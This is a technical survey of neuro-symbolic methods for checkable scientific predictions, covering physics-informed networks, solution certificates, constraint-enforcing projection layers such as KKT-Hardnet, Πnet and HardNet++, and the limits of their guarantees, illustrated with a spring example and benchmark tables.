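# Neuro-symbolic methods for checkable scientific predictions: architectures, guarantees and costs

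## Background: neural predictors, symbolic rules and kinds of guarantee

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules, logic or formal proof. In science, the network usually supplies a fast guess, such as the electric field around a heart catheter, the solution of an equation or a formula that fits some measurements. The symbolic part contains knowledge that can be stated exactly, such as a conservation law, an inequality or a set of axioms. Researchers combine the two because a network alone gives no evidence that a particular output is right, and explicit rules can sometimes provide it. The strength of this evidence varies widely. Some systems guarantee that a prediction conserves mass, which is useful, but the prediction can still be badly wrong. Others prove a limit on how far the prediction is from the true solution.

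### What the networks take in and give out

Physicists write many laws as partial differential equations (PDEs), which relate the rates at which a quantity changes in space and time. Steady electric conduction is a convenient case. If $u$ is the electric potential at each point of a body and $\sigma$ the conductivity there, then

$$\nabla\cdot(\sigma\nabla u)=0,$$

which means that as much current flows out of every small region as flows in. Many potentials satisfy this, and boundary conditions pick out one of them: a fixed voltage on the electrode, zero volts at the ground, no current through insulating walls. A conventional solver divides the body into thousands of cells and computes an approximate $u$ on each.

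The residual is what remains after substituting an approximate solution $\hat u$ into the left-hand side. It is usually not zero, and anyone can compute it from $\hat u$ alone. Users care about the error, the distance between $\hat u$ and the true solution $u$, but computing it directly requires $u$, which is unknown.

A surrogate is a network trained to predict the output of a slower simulation. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) built several for pulsed field ablation, a treatment in which an electrode kills heart tissue with a strong electric field. The simplest takes one number, the ratio of blood conductivity to tissue conductivity, and returns thirteen. Twelve are coefficients that combine stored patterns into the full potential and current, and the last is the logarithm of the impedance, here the electrical resistance between electrode and ground. Dovelos trained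 it on 17 solver runs, and it makes a prediction in about a millisecond. In *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models*, Dovelos (2026) timed the conventional solver at 9.5 seconds on a grid of the same size.

A physics-informed neural network (PINN), which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) introduced in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, does a different job. It takes in the coordinates of a point, in space and usually time, and gives out the value of the solution there, so in the basic form one trained network is one solution. Training can do without solved examples. The program picks points inside the region, on its boundary and at the starting time, as *Physics-Informed Broad Learning System* (2026) sets out, computes the network's derivatives there exactly, and adjusts the weights to shrink a loss of the form

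$$\underset{i}{\text{mean}}\;|\mathcal N[\hat u](x_i)|^2+\lambda\,\underset{j}{\text{mean}}\;|\hat u(y_j)-b(y_j)|^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal N[\hat u]$ is the residual at interior points $x_i$, $b$ the prescribed value at boundary points $y_j$, and $\lambda$ a weight that the user chooses. If measurements are available, another term penalises disagreement with them, according to the review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026).

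The loss covers only the sampled points, and the error between them can be large. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*. Their equation is $f(x)=0$ on the interval from 0 to 1, whose only solution is the zero function. Their candidate equals zero at every sampled point, but climbs steeply to 1 just after each point and drops back just before the next. The training error is exactly zero, the largest error is 1, and adding more points in the same way does not help. Trained networks are normally smoother than this, but *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) reports a trained PINN whose residual fell nearly to zero while its temperature field stayed far from the exact one.

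### Why a low test error says little about one prediction

The usual evidence for a surrogate's accuracy is its average error on test cases kept out of training. A low average can include a large individual error. If 99 predictions out of 100 are exact and one is off by 100%, the mean error is 1%. The average also describes only inputs like the test cases. A user can't infer from it how large the error will be on one new input, because that input may be the rare one with a large error or may be unlike the test cases.

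The ablation surrogate shows the second problem. Dovelos trained it on conductivity ratios from 1.7 to 3.75. Its directly predicted impedance was off by 0.02–0.9% at test ratios inside that range and by 19–140% outside it, and nothing in the output indicated the larger errors. *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* (2026) describes sharp losses of accuracy on unseen parameters or forces as common among neural surrogates.

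A neural predictor can also fail because its outputs affect its later inputs. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, used networks in place of the routine that couples neutrinos to matter in a simulation of a collapsing star. The networks' outputs moved the simulation away from the training data. Across fourteen networks, error on held-out data was almost unrelated to how long the simulation ran before crashing, after they controlled for network family (rank correlation −0.04). One run, which sent doubtful cases back to the exact solver, never crashed but still accumulated a density error of −19.9% over 6,000 steps.

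### Constraints, certificates and the trust boundary

Checking a prediction requires a specification, which is a written statement of the equations, rules and conditions that the output must meet. For the ablation problem, the specification lists the geometry, the conductivities and the boundary conditions.

A designer can impose rules from the specification on a network in two ways. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training loss, like the boundary term above, but outputs may still violate the rule. A hard constraint is built into the model, so every output satisfies the rule exactly or to a stated tolerance. For example, if a solution on the interval from 0 to 1 must be zero at both ends, the designer can multiply the network's output by $x(1-x)$, which makes the result zero there whatever the weights are.

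Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, trained 64 matched pairs of PINNs on problems that involve a quantity and its derivative. One network in each pair computed the derivative from the quantity. The other predicted both separately, with a penalty for disagreement between them. In 53 pairs (83%), the penalised network had the lower equation residual but violated the identity linking the quantity to its derivative, so selecting by residual would have favoured the network with the violation. This shows that a network can reach a low residual in one equation by violating another, but 83% is not an estimate for PINNs in general, because Musah used a light penalty and expects the effect under that condition.

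A certificate is extra data that comes with an answer and lets an independent program, the checker, check a claim about that answer. For example, the factors 89 and 97 certify that 8,633 is not prime. Finding them takes some searching, but the checker only has to multiply them, and it doesn't matter who found them or how. In the ablation work, the certificate is a potential together with a current that conserves charge exactly, and the checker uses this pair to compute proven bounds on quantities such as the impedance. Dovelos traces the approach to proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe, and to certifying algorithms, which return evidence along with each answer.

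The trust boundary separates the parts that must be correct for a guarantee to hold from the parts that need not be. In the ablation papers, the solver or network and the training data lie outside it. About 220 lines of specification, about 790 lines of checker code, two software libraries and the computer they run on lie inside it. If the specification contains a wrong conductivity, the checker will correctly certify the answer to the wrong problem. Dovelos therefore separates verification (did the solver solve the stated model correctly?) from validation (does the model describe real tissue?), and certificates address only verification.

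### The neuro-symbolic field

The idea of combining neural networks with logic is about as old as neural networks. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described idealised neurons as a logical calculus. Research later split into symbolic AI, which used hand-written knowledge and logical inference, and connectionism, which used networks that learn from data. Some researchers still combined the two. In 1994, Towell and Shavlik's KBANN system inserted logical rules into a network and extracted rules from it, and in 1999, Garcez and Zaverucha's CILP combined logic programming with backpropagation, the standard method for training networks. A yearly workshop series on neuro-symbolic methods started in 2005. Interest revived in the mid-2010s with deep learning and grew further after 2020, when large language models made unreliable reasoning a problem for many more people.

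Researchers still have no agreed definition. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems and propose a common form, in which inference means computing

$$F(\varphi)=\int l(\varphi,\omega)\,b_\theta(\varphi,\omega)\,d\omega .$$

Here $\omega$ runs over possible states, $b_\theta$ is the weight that the learned part gives to each, and $l$ is zero for every state that fails the logical requirement on the formula $\varphi$. For example, if a network assigns weights to possible products of a chemical reaction, setting $l$ to zero wherever the atoms do not balance leaves only balanced reactions in the sum. *From Hybrid Mechanistic–Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026) applies the same division to scientific models, using equations and constraints to determine what is admissible and learning to determine what is plausible.

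De Smet and De Raedt favour a strict sense of "neuro-symbolic" that requires symbolic knowledge representation and logical reasoning, which makes a PINN at best a borderline case. Recent accounts of the field are broader. In November 2025, 23 researchers met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to plan how to move the field from laboratory problems to practical use. In the seminar report, *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen write that the field has relied on synthetic tests, such as adding handwritten digits, which don't capture real-world complexity. One working group considered the field distinctive for combining learning, reasoning, interfacing and guarantees. Another argued that "a little logic goes a long way", meaning that light constraints often help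 without a full logical theory of the domain. It also wanted the field to count grammars, state machines and data schemas as symbolic.

The seminar led to *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), which places existing systems on four scales, reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning (RAIL). Reasoning runs from implicit pattern-matching to formal logic. Interfacing concerns how people and systems exchange knowledge, from opaque internal vectors to symbols with exact meanings. Learning runs from fixed hand-written knowledge to systems that keep revising their knowledge. The assurance scale matters most for checkable predictions, and it has five steps: requires external validation, relaxed constraints, mixed constraint handling, verified ex-post (after training) and verified by design. The paper counts physics-aware machine learning as neuro-symbolic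 in many ways, with physical laws as the symbolic knowledge.

The scale is qualitative, and Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that practical use will need formal definitions and metrics. It is also limited for scientific work because it mostly records how and when a requirement enters the system, not what the requirement is. For example, a network that respects rotational symmetry by design ranks at the top of the scale but can still predict the wrong energy for a molecule.

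### Where the symbolic part can sit

Rules in the output layer apply to every prediction before the model returns it. For example, a projection layer replaces the raw output with the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. This guarantees that the output satisfies the constraints for every input, but users have to trust that the layer's code is correct.

Rules can instead act on the trained weights. A verification program computes bounds on the trained network's output, or on its residual, across a whole region of inputs. Mukherjee and colleagues do this for PINNs and related networks. The bounds hold at every point in the region, including unsampled points, but retraining the network invalidates them.

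A checker that checks each output individually doesn't need access to the network's weights. It takes the specification, the answer and the certificate as input, so it works the same way whether the answer came from a network, a conventional solver or a program of unknown origin. However, it has to run again for every prediction, and its result applies only to that prediction.

Finally, the symbolic part can check proposed laws and proofs. Thanapalasingam and colleagues describe two such systems that Cristina Cornelio presented at the Dagstuhl seminar. AI-Descartes fits candidate formulas to data, then uses logical reasoning to select the ones consistent with known axioms. AI-Hilbert searches for laws that fit data and theory at once. In mathematics, a network in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proposes proof steps, and the proof assistant Lean, a program with a small trusted core, checks them.

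### Five kinds of guarantee

Here $\hat u$ is the prediction and $u$ is the true solution of the stated model. The word "guarantee" can mean any of the following.

- The output obeys a rule: $g(\hat u)\le 0$ for every input. The rule may be a bound, a balance or a symmetry.
- The residual is below a bound: $\lVert \mathcal N[\hat u]\rVert\le R$ over the whole region, sampled points or not.
- The error is below a bound: $\lVert \hat u-u\rVert\le\delta$.
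- The claim follows from stated axioms: $A\vdash\varphi$, where $A$ is the list of axioms and $\varphi$ the claim.
- The interval covers the truth on average: $\Pr(Y\in C(X))\ge 1-\alpha$, where $X$ is a random input, $Y$ the true value and $C(X)$ the predicted range. Conformal intervals, which set their width from errors on calibration data, are of this kind. Dovelos notes that the same promise for each individual input is impossible in general without assumptions about the data.

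A residual bound gives an error bound only if we also know how sensitive the solution is to small violations of the equation. Mukherjee and colleagues write the error bound as $\lVert\hat u-u\rVert\le C_0R$, where the stability constant $C_0$ measures this sensitivity. $C_0$ has to be derived by mathematical analysis of the equation, and it can be large.

A mass on a frictionless spring illustrates the difference between rule, residual and error. In suitable units, its position $x$ and velocity $v$ obey $x'=v$ and $v'=-x$. Released from rest at $x=1$, it follows $x=\cos t$, $v=-\sin t$, and a full swing takes about 6.28 units of time. Energy conservation gives the rule $x^2+v^2=1$. A prediction's residual is the length of the vector $(x'-v,\;v'+x)$, and its error is the distance between the predicted and the true $(x,v)$. The four predictions below start at the correct point and run for fifty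 swings, to $t\approx314$.

| Prediction | Largest violation of the energy rule | Largest residual | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs 1% fast: $x=\cos 1.01t$, $v=-\sin 1.01t$ | 0 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Runs twice as fast: $x=\cos 2t$, $v=-\sin 2t$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Slowly loses energy: $x=e^{-0.01t}\cos t$, $v=-e^{-0.01t}\sin t$ | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Carries a fine ripple: $x=\cos t+0.001\sin 1000t$, $v=-\sin t$ | 0.002 | 1 | 0.001 |

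The motion at double speed conserves energy exactly but is otherwise wrong. The motion that loses energy nearly satisfies the equations at every instant, but hardly moves by the end. The rippled motion is the most accurate of the four, but its residual is as large as the top speed of the mass, and velocities computed from its slope would be badly wrong. It also breaks the energy rule slightly, since a small error guarantees that such a rule holds approximately, but not necessarily exactly.

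The prediction that runs 1% fast passes two checks, since it conserves energy exactly and its residual never exceeds 0.01. But after fifty swings it places the mass at the opposite end of the swing from its true position. Because the spring neither amplifies nor damps a disturbance, the stability constant limits the error at time $t$ to at most $t$ times the largest residual. At $t=10$ the bound is 0.1, and the actual error is just under that. At $t=314$ the bound is 3.14, which is useless because the ends of the swing are only 2 apart.

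Proof and average coverage are other kinds of guarantee for the same spring. The two equations imply that $x^2+v^2$ never changes, since its derivative is $2xv-2vx=0$, and a proof assistant can check that step. The theorem applies to exact solutions of the equations, and a network's output is usually not one. For coverage, suppose someone uses the first five swings to calibrate an interval for the prediction that runs 1% fast. The error stays below 0.32 during those swings. The interval can cover 90% of new moments drawn from them and still miss the fiftieth swing, where the error reaches 2.

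## Output layers that force predictions to obey equations and inequalities

A network is normally trained with the projection layer in place, so it learns weights that give good predictions after the layer moves its raw output to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. For linear equations, a single formula gives that point. Inequalities require an iterative algorithm, and if the constraints are nonlinear, the algorithm may converge to a different point or not converge.

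### A formula for linear equations

Write $\hat y$ for the raw output, a list of numbers, and $By=b$ for the rules, with one row of the matrix $B$ per equation. The layer has to minimise $\tfrac12\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2$ subject to $By=b$. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each equation, collects the multipliers in a vector $\lambda$, and sets the derivative of

$$\tfrac12\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda^\top(By-b)$$

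with respect to $y$ to zero. This gives $y=\hat y-B^\top\lambda$. Putting that into $By=b$ gives $BB^\top\lambda=B\hat y-b$, and therefore

$$y=\hat y-B^\top(BB^\top)^{-1}(B\hat y-b).$$

The inverse exists as long as none of the equations follows from the others. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula in a system called KKT-Hardnet. The formula works even when the rules are nonlinear in the network's input, because the input values are already known when the layer runs.

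One of their test problems has two inputs between 1 and 2 and the outputs $y_1=x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $y_2=4x_1^2+4x_2^3-2x_2^2$, which always satisfy the rule $y_1+0.5y_2=3x_1^2+2x_2^3$. At $x_1=x_2=1$, the rule becomes $y_1+0.5y_2=5$, and the true answer is $(2,6)$. If the network predicts $(3,6)$, it violates the rule by $3+3-5=1$. The output coefficients in the rule are $B=(1,\,0.5)$, so $BB^\top=1.25$, and the layer subtracts $(1/1.25)B=0.8\times(1,\,0.5)$ to return $(2.2,\,5.6)$. This reduces the distance from the true answer from 1 to about 0.45.

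The error had to fall in this case, and the reason covers inequalities too. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and the solutions of linear equations and inequalities always form such a set. Let $p$ be the point of a convex set nearest to $\hat y$, and let the truth $t$ also lie in the set. The line from $p$ to $t$ stays in the set, so a small move from $p$ towards $t$ can't bring us closer to $\hat y$. The angle at $p$ between the directions to $\hat y$ and to $t$ is therefore at least 90 degrees, or $(\hat y-p)\cdot(t-p)\le 0$. Expanding $\lVert\hat y-t\rVert^2$ then gives

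$$\lVert p-t\rVert^2\le\lVert\hat y-t\rVert^2-\lVert\hat y-p\rVert^2 .$$

So projection never increases the distance to the truth, and reduces it whenever the layer moves the output at all.

This guarantee is real but narrow. It covers only the total distance from the truth, so individual values can get worse. In the example, $y_2$ was exactly right before the correction and is off by 0.4 after it. The guarantee also requires the truth to obey the rule, so a wrong number in $b$ can pull a good prediction away from the right answer. Errors along the line $y_1+0.5y_2=5$ are not corrected. For example, the layer leaves the prediction $(1,8)$ unchanged because it obeys the rule, although its error is 2.24. Finally, the inequality compares one raw output before and after projection, not a network trained with the layer and one trained without it, so training with the layer could still produce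 a worse network.

On this problem, after 1,200 passes through the training data, KKT-Hardnet had a mean squared error of 7.9 on validation data, against 12.5 for the same network without the layer. It violated the rule by about $4\times10^{-7}$ on average, against 2.5 for the plain network. A third network, with a soft constraint, was a weak baseline, with an error of 100 and a violation as large as the plain network's. Iftakher and colleagues also tested the layer on a simulated distillation column with four linear balances, which the data obeyed to about $10^{-9}$. There the layer cut the squared error by roughly a quarter.

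### Weighted distances and uncertain predictions

"Nearest" depends on units and on how much we trust each output. Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*, measure distance as $(y-\hat y)^\top Q(y-\hat y)$, where the matrix $Q$ makes some changes more expensive than others. The formula becomes

$$y=\hat y-Q^{-1}B^\top(BQ^{-1}B^\top)^{-1}(B\hat y-b).$$

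If changes to $y_2$ are weighted ten times as heavily as changes to $y_1$, the layer turns $(3,6)$ into about $(2.02,\,5.95)$, with an error of 0.05. But the same weights turn $(2,8)$ into about $(1.02,\,7.95)$, which raises the error from 2 to 2.18. The guarantee holds for the weighted distance, but the ordinary distance can grow when the larger weight is on the less accurate output.

Utkarsh and colleagues' main purpose is to constrain a whole probability distribution. Their network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records the variance of each output and how the outputs vary together. With plain distances, let $P=I-B^\top(BB^\top)^{-1}B$. Projecting every possible sample gives a distribution with mean and covariance

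$$\hat\mu=P\mu+B^\top(BB^\top)^{-1}b,\qquad \hat\Sigma=P\Sigma P^\top .$$

This projection is exact for linear equations if the distribution belongs to a family, such as the normal, that keeps its form under linear maps. For the rule $y_1+0.5y_2=5$, if the network gives both outputs a variance of 1 and no correlation, projection changes the variances to 0.2 and 0.8 and the correlation to −1, so every sample lies on the line. The smaller variances are only as trustworthy as the network's original ones, because the rule removes uncertainty across the line but doesn't determine where on the line the true value is.

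For nonlinear constraints, the covariance formula is a first-order approximation that replaces $P$ with the derivative of the projection at the mean. Samples from the approximate distribution can slightly violate the constraints, so the system can instead project each sample at prediction time. Training uses the mean and covariance directly instead of sampling, which Utkarsh and colleagues say cuts computation by up to three to five times. They report up to 15 times lower squared error than their baselines on tasks that include PDEs and time series.

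### Inequalities: splitting the problem in two

A layer that enforces inequalities generally cannot use a single formula, because it has to work out which limits the answer will reach. OptNet (Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter, 2017) does this by solving a small optimisation problem inside the network at every prediction. DC3 (Priya Donti, David Rolnick and Zico Kolter, 2021) uses the network to predict some of the outputs, computes the rest from the equations, and then takes gradient steps to reduce any violations of the inequalities. It is fast, but some violations may remain after a fixed number of steps.

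Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, describe a projection layer for convex sets that exploits the structure of the problem. Suppose the rules are $Ey=q$ and $l\le Cy\le u$. Πnet adds a helper variable $w$, meant to equal $Cy$, and splits the rules into two sets:

- $\mathcal A$ contains the pairs $(y,w)$ with $Ey=q$ and $w=Cy$. These are linear equations, so the formula above gives the nearest point.
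- $\mathcal K$ contains the pairs with $l\le w\le u$. Here the nearest point comes from clipping each entry of $w$ to its limits.

Limits on $y$ itself can go straight into $\mathcal K$. Each projection is cheap, and the layer needs the nearest point that lies in both sets. It finds it with the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which keeps a running point $s$ and repeats

$$z=\Pi_{\mathcal A}(s),\qquad t=\Pi_{\mathcal K}\!\left(\frac{2z-s+2\sigma\hat y}{1+2\sigma}\right),\qquad s\leftarrow s+\omega(t-z).$$

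$\Pi$ is projection, and $\sigma$ and $\omega$ are tuning numbers. The point $z$ obeys the equations. To get $t$, the algorithm reflects $s$ through $z$, pulls the result towards the raw output and clips it to the limits. The formula for the helper part of $t$ omits $\hat y$ and the division. The algorithm then uses the difference between $t$ and $z$ to shift $s$. Grontas and colleagues prove that $z$ and $t$ converge to the allowed point nearest the raw output, provided some point satisfies the equations and lies strictly within the limits.

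Adding the limit $y_1\le2$ to the earlier example, whose rule is $y_1+0.5y_2=5$, shows how the iteration works. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\omega=1$, the iteration starts from $s=\hat y=(3,6)$ and gives successive values of $z$ of $(2.2,\,5.6)$, $(2.16,\,5.68)$ and $(2.128,\,5.744)$, which approach $(2,6)$. Each value satisfies the equation exactly but exceeds the limit by an amount that shrinks by a fifth at each step and is about $4\times10^{-6}$ after 50 steps.

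In general, Πnet returns $z$, so it guarantees that the equations hold up to rounding after any finite number of steps, but the inequalities hold only approximately. In the example, returning the clipped point $t$ instead would satisfy the inequalities but meet the equations only approximately. A user who cannot accept even a tiny excess could set the layer's limit slightly inside the real one, then check the output.

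Training needs to know how the projected output changes when the raw output changes. The obvious way is to differentiate through all the steps, which means storing every one of them. Πnet uses implicit differentiation instead. Once the iteration has settled, $s$ satisfies $s=\Phi(s,\hat y)$, where $\Phi$ is one full step. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial\hat y}=\left(I-\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial s}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial\hat y},$$

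so the program needs only the final point and the solution of one linear system. It solves that system approximately, and the matrix sometimes has no inverse. A poor solution can slow the training down, but it doesn't affect whether the outputs obey the rules, since that depends only on the forward iteration.

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on optimisation problems, where the network must output a solution that has a low objective value and obeys the constraints. The larger problems have 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. The constraints are always convex, but the objective function is non-convex in half the tests. The table gives median times on a machine with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. The conventional solver is OSQP for convex objectives, set up to reuse work between similar problems, and IPOPT for non-convex ones.

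| Problem | Πnet, one problem | Solver, one problem | Πnet, 1,024 problems | Solver, 1,024 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex cost, 100 variables | 5.5 ms | 0.6 ms | 13 ms | 0.62 s |
| Convex cost, 1,000 variables | 6.3 ms | 60 ms | 0.28 s | 62 s |
| Non-convex cost, 100 variables | 5.6 ms | 33 ms | 13 ms | 42 s |
| Non-convex cost, 1,000 variables | 6.3 ms | 10.2 s | 0.28 s | 3.0 hours |

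For a single small convex problem, the solver is about nine times faster, so a network offers no speed advantage. The network's advantage appears with larger problems, difficult objective functions and large batches. Some of the batch advantage comes from parallel hardware, since the solver's times suggest that it solved the 1,024 problems one at a time. The two also differ in accuracy. Grontas and colleagues count a Πnet answer as solved if it violates no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective value is at most 5% above the solver's, though most answers are well within these limits. DC3 was faster than Πnet, taking 1.6 ms for one large non-convex problem, but it violated constraints on the large problems by too much to be useful.

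Πnet's specialised layer saves the most time during training. On the small non-convex problems, 25 passes through the training data took 4 seconds on the graphics card and 28 seconds on the processor, compared with about 10 minutes using cvxpylayers, a general-purpose optimisation layer. On the large problems, JAXopt, a more modern general layer, needed about 14 hours. Some of Πnet's speed comes from preparation. Rescaling the constraint matrix and tuning $\sigma$ automatically, which takes about two minutes, let the layer work with 50 iterations on the large problems, rather than the 350 it needed with tuning alone.

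Grontas and colleagues tested a simpler method, which trains an ordinary network and projects its outputs only when making predictions. With about 8 seconds of training, its answers had objective values 2.2% above the optimum on average, compared with 0.2% when the network was trained through the projection layer. More training didn't close the gap. The constraint violations were the same because both versions used the same projection at prediction time.

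### Curved rules

Many scientific rules are nonlinear in the outputs. A flow rate multiplied by a concentration appears in every chemical mass balance, for instance, and a layer may have to predict both. KKT-Hardnet handles such rules through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that the nearest point normally has to satisfy. For equations $h_i(y)=0$ and inequalities $g_j(y)\le0$ they are

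$$y-\hat y+\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla h_i(y)+\sum_j\mu_j\nabla g_j(y)=0,$$
$$h_i(y)=0,\qquad g_j(y)+s_j=0,\qquad \mu_j\ge0,\quad s_j\ge0,\quad \mu_js_j=0.$$

The slack $s_j$ measures how far the output is from the limit, and $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the limit affects the output. At least one of them must be zero, because a limit that the output hasn't reached has no effect on it. The conditions on $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are awkward for an equation solver, so Iftakher and colleagues replace them with the Fischer–Burmeister equation $\mu_j+s_j-\sqrt{\mu_j^2+s_j^2}=0$, which holds exactly when those conditions do.

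The layer now has as many equations as unknowns, and it solves them by Newton's method, starting from the raw output. Each step approximates the equations $F=0$ by linear ones at the current point. The layer solves these, written $J\,\Delta=-F$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of $F$, and moves by some fraction of $\Delta$. If $J$ has no inverse, the layer adds a small stabilising term. It stops when it reaches a set tolerance or after a fixed number of steps, such as 30.

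Without convexity, the KKT conditions can hold at points that aren't nearest to the raw prediction. For the spring in the background section, the energy rule $x^2+v^2=1$ is a circle. If the raw prediction is $(0.5,\,0)$, the conditions hold at $(1,0)$, the nearest point on the circle, and also at $(-1,0)$, the farthest. Newton's method can end at either kind of point, depending on where it starts and how it steps.

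Even moving a prediction to the true nearest allowed point may increase its error. If the spring's real state is $(0,-1)$, the raw prediction has an error of 1.12 and its projection $(1,0)$ has an error of 1.41. An exact projection at most doubles the error, because the real state is itself an allowed point and so the layer moves the prediction no farther than its original distance from that state. This bound isn't guaranteed for a Newton iteration that ends at a point other than the nearest one.

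The first example of Iftakher and colleagues shows how little a satisfied rule can say about accuracy. The true outputs are $y_1=8x^3+5$ and $y_2=2x-1$ for $x$ between 1 and 2, and the rule is $y_1-y_2^3-12x^2+6x-6=0$. They trained three versions of one small network on 1,200 points, with these results on 300 validation points:

| Network | Mean violation of the rule | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
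| Plain network | 9.13 | 123.5 |
| Soft-constrained PINN | 0.124 | 606.6 |
| KKT-Hardnet | $3.5\times10^{-8}$ | 75.9 |

KKT-Hardnet reduces the violation more than a millionfold compared with the PINN and also has the lowest error. But a squared error of 75.9 means a typical miss of almost 9, for outputs that run from 13 to 69 and from 1 to 3. Predictions can satisfy the equation and still be this far off because one equation can't determine two outputs. At $x=1.5$, the correct outputs are $y_1=32$ and $y_2=2$. If the network predicts $y_2=2.5$, the equation holds exactly at $y_1=39.6$. The cubic term turns a small error in $y_2$ into a large one in $y_1$, and the layer corrects neither because the equation is satisfied.

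All three errors are large for such a simple target, which suggests that the networks had not finished learning. The comparison may therefore reflect how quickly each network improves more than how accurate it could become. The PINN's result also depends on the high penalty weight of 100.

Enforcing the constraints reduced accuracy in the pooling problem, a standard test in which streams with different sulphur contents have to share a tank. The constraints include products of unknowns and two limits on sulphur. The mean violation fell from 551 for the plain network to $10^{-5}$, but the squared error rose from 68 to 92. Enforcing the distillation column's nonlinear balances also reduced accuracy.

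### When the iteration provably converges

Newton's method comes with no promise that it will reach the allowed set from a given starting point. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, give a method that does, under stated conditions. It builds on HardNet, by Youngjae Min and Navid Azizan, which has a closed formula for linear equations and inequalities. Let $c(y)$ be the constrained quantities, $J$ their derivatives, and $r(y)$ the amount by which each one exceeds its upper limit or, as a negative number, falls short of its lower one. The HardNet step is

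$$y\leftarrow y-J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}r(y).$$

This looks like the projection formula, except that inequalities that already hold stay in $J$ with $r=0$, so the step moves parallel to their boundaries. Correcting one violated constraint therefore never violates another when the boundaries are flat, but if they are curved, the output can move in a direction that never reaches the allowed set.

HardNet++ repeats the step with a damping term, $y\leftarrow y-J^\top(JJ^\top+\varepsilon I)^{-1}r(y)$. The damping permits some movement across the boundaries of satisfied rules and shortens steps that would leave the region where the linear approximation is accurate. It also ensures that $JJ^\top+\varepsilon I$ is invertible, even when there are more rules than outputs.

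The theorem concerns the total violation $V(y)=\tfrac12\lVert r(y)\rVert^2$. It assumes that the slope of $V$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, that $c$ changes at a rate of at most $G$, and that $\lVert\nabla V\rVert^2\ge2\mu V$ for some $\mu>0$, so that the slope vanishes only where the violation does. If an allowed point exists and $\varepsilon>L/2$, then after $k$ steps

$$V(y_k)\le(1-2\mu\kappa)^kV(y_0),$$

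where $\kappa>0$ depends on $\varepsilon$, $L$ and $G$. The violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor each time, so enough steps reach any tolerance.

The assumption about slopes is the hardest to satisfy. It holds if the derivatives of the violated rules stay clearly independent of each other. It fails for the spring's energy rule at $x=v=0$, where the violation is large but its slope is zero, so an iteration that starts there never moves. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the iteration ends at the nearest point, so reaching the allowed set doesn't imply a smaller error. $L$ and $\mu$ are hard to work out for a real set of rules, so users can rarely determine from the theorem how many steps are enough.

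In Goertzen and colleagues' own test of HardNet++, a network plans ten moves for a wheeled robot that has to avoid an obstacle, a task with 50 variables and 80 constraints. After 500 iterations, the average violation of the equations of motion is 0.0013, but the largest over 100 starting positions is 0.058. The largest for a soft-constrained network is 0.21. DC3 satisfies these equations exactly because it computes part of the plan from them, but it violates the inequalities by up to 0.066, compared with 0.01 for HardNet++. The objective value of DC3's plans is also 14% above the optimum on average, compared with 1.4% for HardNet++.

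If an output layer enforces equations and inequalities iteratively, a user can at least detect a failure by substituting the output into them. This check is quick and doesn't require trusting the iteration.

### Totals that must stay constant

A conservation law often concerns a whole field rather than a few outputs. The total amount of heat in an insulated rod is the integral of the temperature along it, while a PINN returns the temperature at one point at a time. Baez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, evaluate the network at $n$ evenly spaced points and approximate the integral by the sum $\Delta x\sum_iu_i$. If the total has to be $c$, this is one linear equation, and the projection formula reduces to

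$$u_i\leftarrow u_i+\frac{c}{n\,\Delta x}-\frac1n\sum_ju_j .$$

To conserve the integral of $u$, the layer adds the same constant to every value. To conserve the integral of $u^2$, which often represents energy, it multiplies every value by $\sqrt{c/(\Delta x\sum_ju_j^2)}$, where $c$ is the correct value of that integral and $\Delta x$ is the grid spacing. To conserve both, it subtracts the mean, rescales the remainder and adds the correct mean. None of these operations can correct the position of a misplaced wave.

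The guarantee covers the sum over the grid points, so the real integral is conserved only as accurately as the grid approximates it. The guarantee also requires the correct value of $c$, which for a closed system can be computed from the starting state. Baez and colleagues tested a reaction–diffusion system whose total grows, so they took $c$ from an existing numerical solution and interpolated between its time steps.

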